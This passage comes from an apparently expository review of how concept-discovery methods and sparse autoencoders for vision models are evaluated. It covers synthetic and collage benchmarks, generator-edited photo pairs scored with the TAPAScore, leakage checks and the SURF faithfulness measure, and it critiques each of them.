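Posada-Moreno and colleagues repeated the test with five network designs and 20 random seeds. Their method, which clusters descriptions of single pixels, located the parts about as well as ACE. It was better at giving high importance to the relevant parts and low importance to the rest. In one run on AB, it found separate concepts for the A, the B and the plus sign, while ACE found none for the A. Such a miss doesn't lower representation correctness, which averages only over the aligned concepts.

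A larger problem is that the researchers know what is in the images but not what the classifier learned from them. A classifier could solve AB by detecting green and ignoring shapes. A concept for green would then cover the B perfectly and count as aligned. Only the right-hand side distinguishes an O from a C, but the mask covers the whole letter. Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the model learned the intended features.

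### Collages of objects

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, used a similar idea to test SAEs. They had the image generator Midjourney draw twelve sets of 9 to 20 objects, such as gems, birds or watches, and pasted four different objects from a set into each image. They ran the collages through a pretrained model, pooled its activations into one vector per image, and trained an SAE with exactly as many latents as there were objects. The score for object $j$ is

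$$\text{Accuracy}_j = \max_{\lambda,\, i} P\big((z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big),$$

the share of images that the best latent $i$ classifies correctly with the best threshold $\lambda$. Here $y_j$ is 1 if the object is in the image and 0 otherwise.

Across four models, TopK SAEs averaged 0.81 to 0.83, and the paper's own Archetypal SAE averaged 0.95 to 0.96. The Archetypal SAE keeps its dictionary directions close to the data by requiring each one to be a weighted average of real activations (in practice, of cluster centres).

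Accuracy is again high even for a latent that is never active. Such a latent scores 0.80 if each image shows 4 of 20 objects, and 0.56 if each shows 4 of 9. TopK's 0.82 may therefore be only modestly better than the score of such a latent, while 0.95 is clearly better.

The collages also leave out most of what makes real images difficult. The objects lack the strong associations found in real scenes, so a court doesn't make a ball more likely. No category contains a narrower one, as dogs include beagles. The SAE starts with the right number of latents, and with at most 20 objects, the model doesn't have to represent many concepts in few dimensions. Because these conditions are so easy, the test can reveal an SAE's failures but provides little evidence about how well it would work on CLIP's activations for ordinary photographs.

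Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) criticise the usual artificial tests of language-model SAEs for similar reasons. Their benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, uses artificial activations with correlated concepts, hierarchies and superposition. On this benchmark, SAEs based on matching pursuit, the approach behind MP-SAE, improved their reconstructions by exploiting noise from superposition without learning the true concepts, a problem that a simpler test might not have revealed.

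### Editing real photographs

Klotz and colleagues wanted image pairs that look like real photographs, so they edited pictures from CUB and COCO with the image generator Flux2. For the bird pairs, called synCUB, they used the 33 species and 45 attributes from SUB. They couldn't use SUB's own images because these compare different birds, not the same bird before and after a change. To give a bird a spotted breast, for example, they proceeded as follows:

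1. Take a photograph of a bird with a solid-coloured breast.
2. Choose a reference photograph of a bird whose spotted breast was labelled with high confidence. It comes from one of the three species that most often have this attribute.
3. Give Flux2 both photographs and tell it to change only the breast pattern, keeping the bird's identity, pose and background.
4. Have a classifier trained on real CUB photographs check the edited attributes in both images. If it gets either image wrong, people inspect the pair.

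This gave 3,063 pairs covering 43 attributes. The classifier flagged 54% of them, and the reviewers removed 130 pairs.

The researchers made the COCO pairs, called synCOCO, only by removing objects, because adding them would often give an implausible result, such as a car where a table had been. In each photograph, they picked the kind of object with the fewest instances, or the largest one if there was a tie, and used Flux2 to remove every instance of it.

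Of 9,000 images edited to remove an object, 2,504 passed the classifier check. Reviewers rejected 903 of these, mostly because part of the object was still visible. They also reviewed 1,488 flagged pairs, giving priority to rare objects, and accepted 933. The final 2,534 pairs cover 79 of COCO's 80 categories, because no edit that removed a computer mouse was good enough.

### From image pairs to a score

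Matching on the original photographs has already given each attribute a coalition of up to three latents. When an edit changes a breast from solid to spotted, the coalition for "spotted" should switch on and the one for "solid" should switch off.

Let $z_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active on the original image and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat z_i$ be the same for the edited image. A coalition is active if any of its latents is. If $I_{\text{add}}$ and $I_{\text{rem}}$ are the coalitions for the added and removed attributes, their responses are

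$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} z_i, \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} z_i .$$

Each response is 1 if the coalition switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it stays the same. Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

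$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

Here are four invented pairs in which the breast changes from solid to spotted:

| Pair | "Spotted" coalition, before → after | $\delta_{\text{add}}$ | "Solid" coalition, before → after | $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off → on | 1 | on → off | −1 |
| 2 | off → on | 1 | on → on | 0 |
| 3 | on → on | 0 | on → off | −1 |
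| 4 | off → off | 0 | off → on | 1 |

The averages are $\Delta_{\text{add}} = 0.5$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = -0.25$, so the TAPAScore is 0.75. The best possible score is 2. On synCOCO, where nothing is added, Klotz and colleagues set $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ to zero. The best score there is 1, so the two datasets' scores aren't comparable.

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is also the share of edited images that activate the coalition minus the share of originals that do, which is 3/4 − 1/4 in the example. The calculation therefore doesn't use the pairing, but the pairing matters because it makes the two sets of images alike in everything except the attribute. A coalition that responds to a bird's species is equally active on both sets, so its $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is zero even if it matched the labels well.

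Like the matching, the score ignores activation strength, so a latent that falls from 5 to 0.1 counts as unchanged. Klotz and colleagues report that their yes/no matching nearly always gets a higher TAPAScore than matching by strength, but this comparison favours their method because the score uses only yes/no values.

### Larger dictionaries match better but respond worse

The table shows how the TAPAScore changes as the dictionary grows from 128 to 4,096 latents, for coalitions of up to three.

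| SAE type | synCUB, CLIP | synCUB, DINOv2 | synCOCO, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | peaks early, then falls sharply | peaks at 256–512, then falls less sharply | rises to about 512–1,024, then falls |
| BatchTopK | follows the matching score, which peaks at 512 | fairly stable | rises to about 512–1,024, then falls |
| Matryoshka | follows the matching score, which peaks at 256 | highest in the largest dictionaries | rises to 2,048, then levels off, but is lower overall |
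| JumpReLU | varies around a stable level | peaks at 256–512, then falls moderately | falls only at 4,096 |

The TAPAScore and the label-matching score differ most clearly for TopK on CUB with CLIP. The matching score rises up to 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore starts falling at a much smaller dictionary size. Choosing the dictionary by its matching score would therefore give latents that fit the labels well but often fail to respond when the attribute changes.

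One plausible explanation is that larger dictionaries contain more latents for particular kinds of birds. For example, three such latents might together cover most birds with yellow throats. Their coalition would match "yellow throat" well on real photographs, but it wouldn't respond when Flux2 gives a yellow throat to another kind of bird.

Chance matches could produce the same pattern, because they would also fail on the edited pairs, and they are more likely in larger dictionaries. Scoring the coalitions on new, unedited photographs would help separate the explanations, because matches based on the kind of bird should still score well there and chance matches should not.

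Klotz and colleagues also correlated the two scores, using one data point per combination of SAE type and dictionary size. On synCUB, the correlation was positive for every matching method and highest for coalitions selected with $\beta = 0.5$. On synCOCO, it was near zero for coalitions and negative for single latents, because matching kept improving in large dictionaries while the TAPAScore fell.

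Label matching is still useful for selecting the latents that the edits test, and trained SAEs have a clearly higher TAPAScore than untrained ones. But on COCO, a higher matching score gives no reason to expect a better response to edits. The correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the better-matched latents within one SAE respond more reliably. The averages also cover different labels, since the CUB matching score uses all 312 attributes and the edits change only 43.

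Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. This is reasonable for CLIP, but the results for DINOv2 are less clear, because its TAPAScores fell less in large dictionaries and rose for Matryoshka SAEs on synCUB.

### Do other concepts change too?

A coalition could get a good TAPAScore even if many unrelated coalitions changed at the same time. To check for this leakage, Klotz and colleagues measured how often coalitions switched on or off for attributes that the edit shouldn't have changed. The average was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB, where it ranged from 0.18 for TopK to 0.24 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They consider these values low and conclude that leakage can't explain the high TAPAScores.

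A rate of 0.21 means that about one in five of these coalitions changed, which is hard to call low without a comparison. If each coalition were active on 12% of images, two unrelated photographs would differ on $2 \times 0.12 \times 0.88$, or 21%, of the coalitions. The real coalitions may be active much more often, in which case 0.21 would be a good result.

Sending photographs through Flux2 without asking for any change would be a useful comparison. It would also address the problem that some latents may respond to the difference between the originals, which are all real photographs, and the edited images, which all come from a generator.

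### How clean are the edits?

The classifier is a weak safeguard because its F1 was only 0.58 on real CUB photographs and 0.42 on the edited ones, and it checked only the attributes that were supposed to change. The human review is more convincing, especially for synCOCO, where a person approved every remaining pair.

In synCUB, people reviewed only the pairs that the classifier flagged. To estimate how many of the unflagged pairs were bad edits, Klotz and colleagues mixed 150 of them with 150 flagged pairs and reviewed all 300 without knowing which were which. They rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones, and put the remaining error rate at roughly 10%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the original review removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs.

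A failed edit lowers the score of every SAE. If 10% of edits fail, a perfect coalition would get 1.8 instead of 2. Edits that change something extra are a bigger problem because they can reward the wrong latent. The reviewers had a separate category for these edits, and the paper's description suggests that they kept the pairs.

An image generator also learns from images in which attributes occur together, so its edits can reintroduce the correlations they were meant to remove. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) gives an example from CelebA. When an earlier editing method made young faces look old, it put dark patches on some women's chins, because beards and age are correlated among the men in the data. A latent for beards could then appear to respond to age. In synCUB, Flux2 might similarly copy more from the reference bird than its breast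 pattern.

One could measure how much an edit changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) encodes both images with a separate network and takes the difference $\Delta$ between the two codes. It then computes the Hoyer sparsity, which for a code with $n$ entries is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert\Delta\rVert_1 / \lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1} .$$

The result is 1 if a single entry of the code changes and 0 if all entries change equally. But the result depends on how well the code separates attributes. If one entry covers both beards and age, changing both counts as a single change.

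Removing an object is also a weaker test than adding one. A latent that requires both a ball and a court switches off when the ball disappears, so it gets full credit as a "sports ball" latent. Adding a ball to an image of a kitchen table would reveal the mistake. Klotz and colleagues avoided such edits because the images would be unlike the model's training data, but unusual combinations best separate concepts that normally occur together.

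The edits cover the colours, shapes and patterns of birds and the presence of everyday objects. They do not cover emotions or actions, which would be harder to edit. Making a neutral face look frightened requires changing the eyes, brows and mouth together, and people might disagree about the result. The difference between "playing guitar" and "holding a guitar" might be only the position of a few fingers.

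### Whether the model uses the concept

A latent can respond correctly to every edit and still have no effect on the model's output. Researchers usually test for an effect by removing the concept from the activations and measuring how much the output changes. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, consider this unreliable because setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may disturb other concepts. It can also produce activations that no real image would, and a network may behave unpredictably on those.

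Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), tries to reproduce the model's outputs from the concepts. If $c_k$ is the strength of concept $k$ and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its stated importance for class $i$, the predicted class score is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_k .$$

They keep this formula simple because a person reading the explanation would have to do the same calculation to see how it leads to the output. They then compare the predicted scores with the model's own, and do the same for the class probabilities $\hat p_i$ and $p_i$. The error in the probabilities for one image is

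$$\tfrac12 \sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i| .$$

If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the concepts predict 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2.

Kumar and Ahuja first checked the measure itself. When they used the classifier's own weights as the explanation, the error was 0. It rose to 0.862 with random importances and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. An earlier measure gave a perfect score with random importances because it doesn't take importances into account. Another measure, which trains a small network to fill in the missing steps, gave random concepts a better score than the classifier's own weights.

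They then compared seven discovery methods on a ResNet-50 trained to classify Caltech-101, allowing five concepts per class. The SAE had the lowest error in the probabilities, at 0.195, and the next best method had 0.384. CRAFT's concepts predicted the same top class as the model for 90.6% of the images, but its error was 0.878, most of which would have been missed by looking only at the top class. In a separate test on age estimation, the SAE's predictions differed from the model's by 3.67 years on average.

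Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the model. For the SAE, this conclusion depends on how much error one accepts, and there is no agreed limit. The test allowed only five concepts per class, and the SAE predicted the model's top class 99.2% of the time. With more concepts, its error fell at first, then fluctuated.

SURF evaluates a whole set of concepts, and a low error doesn't show that any of them has the right name. The classifier's own weights get a perfect score whether or not anyone can understand them. The measure also works only at the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of the activations. Choi and Lim's SAE uses activations from one layer earlier in CLIP, so SURF can't evaluate it. The SAEs of Klotz and colleagues use activations from the last layer. With a linear classifier on the same embeddings, one could test whether a latent responds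 to a spotted breast and how much it contributes to the predicted species.
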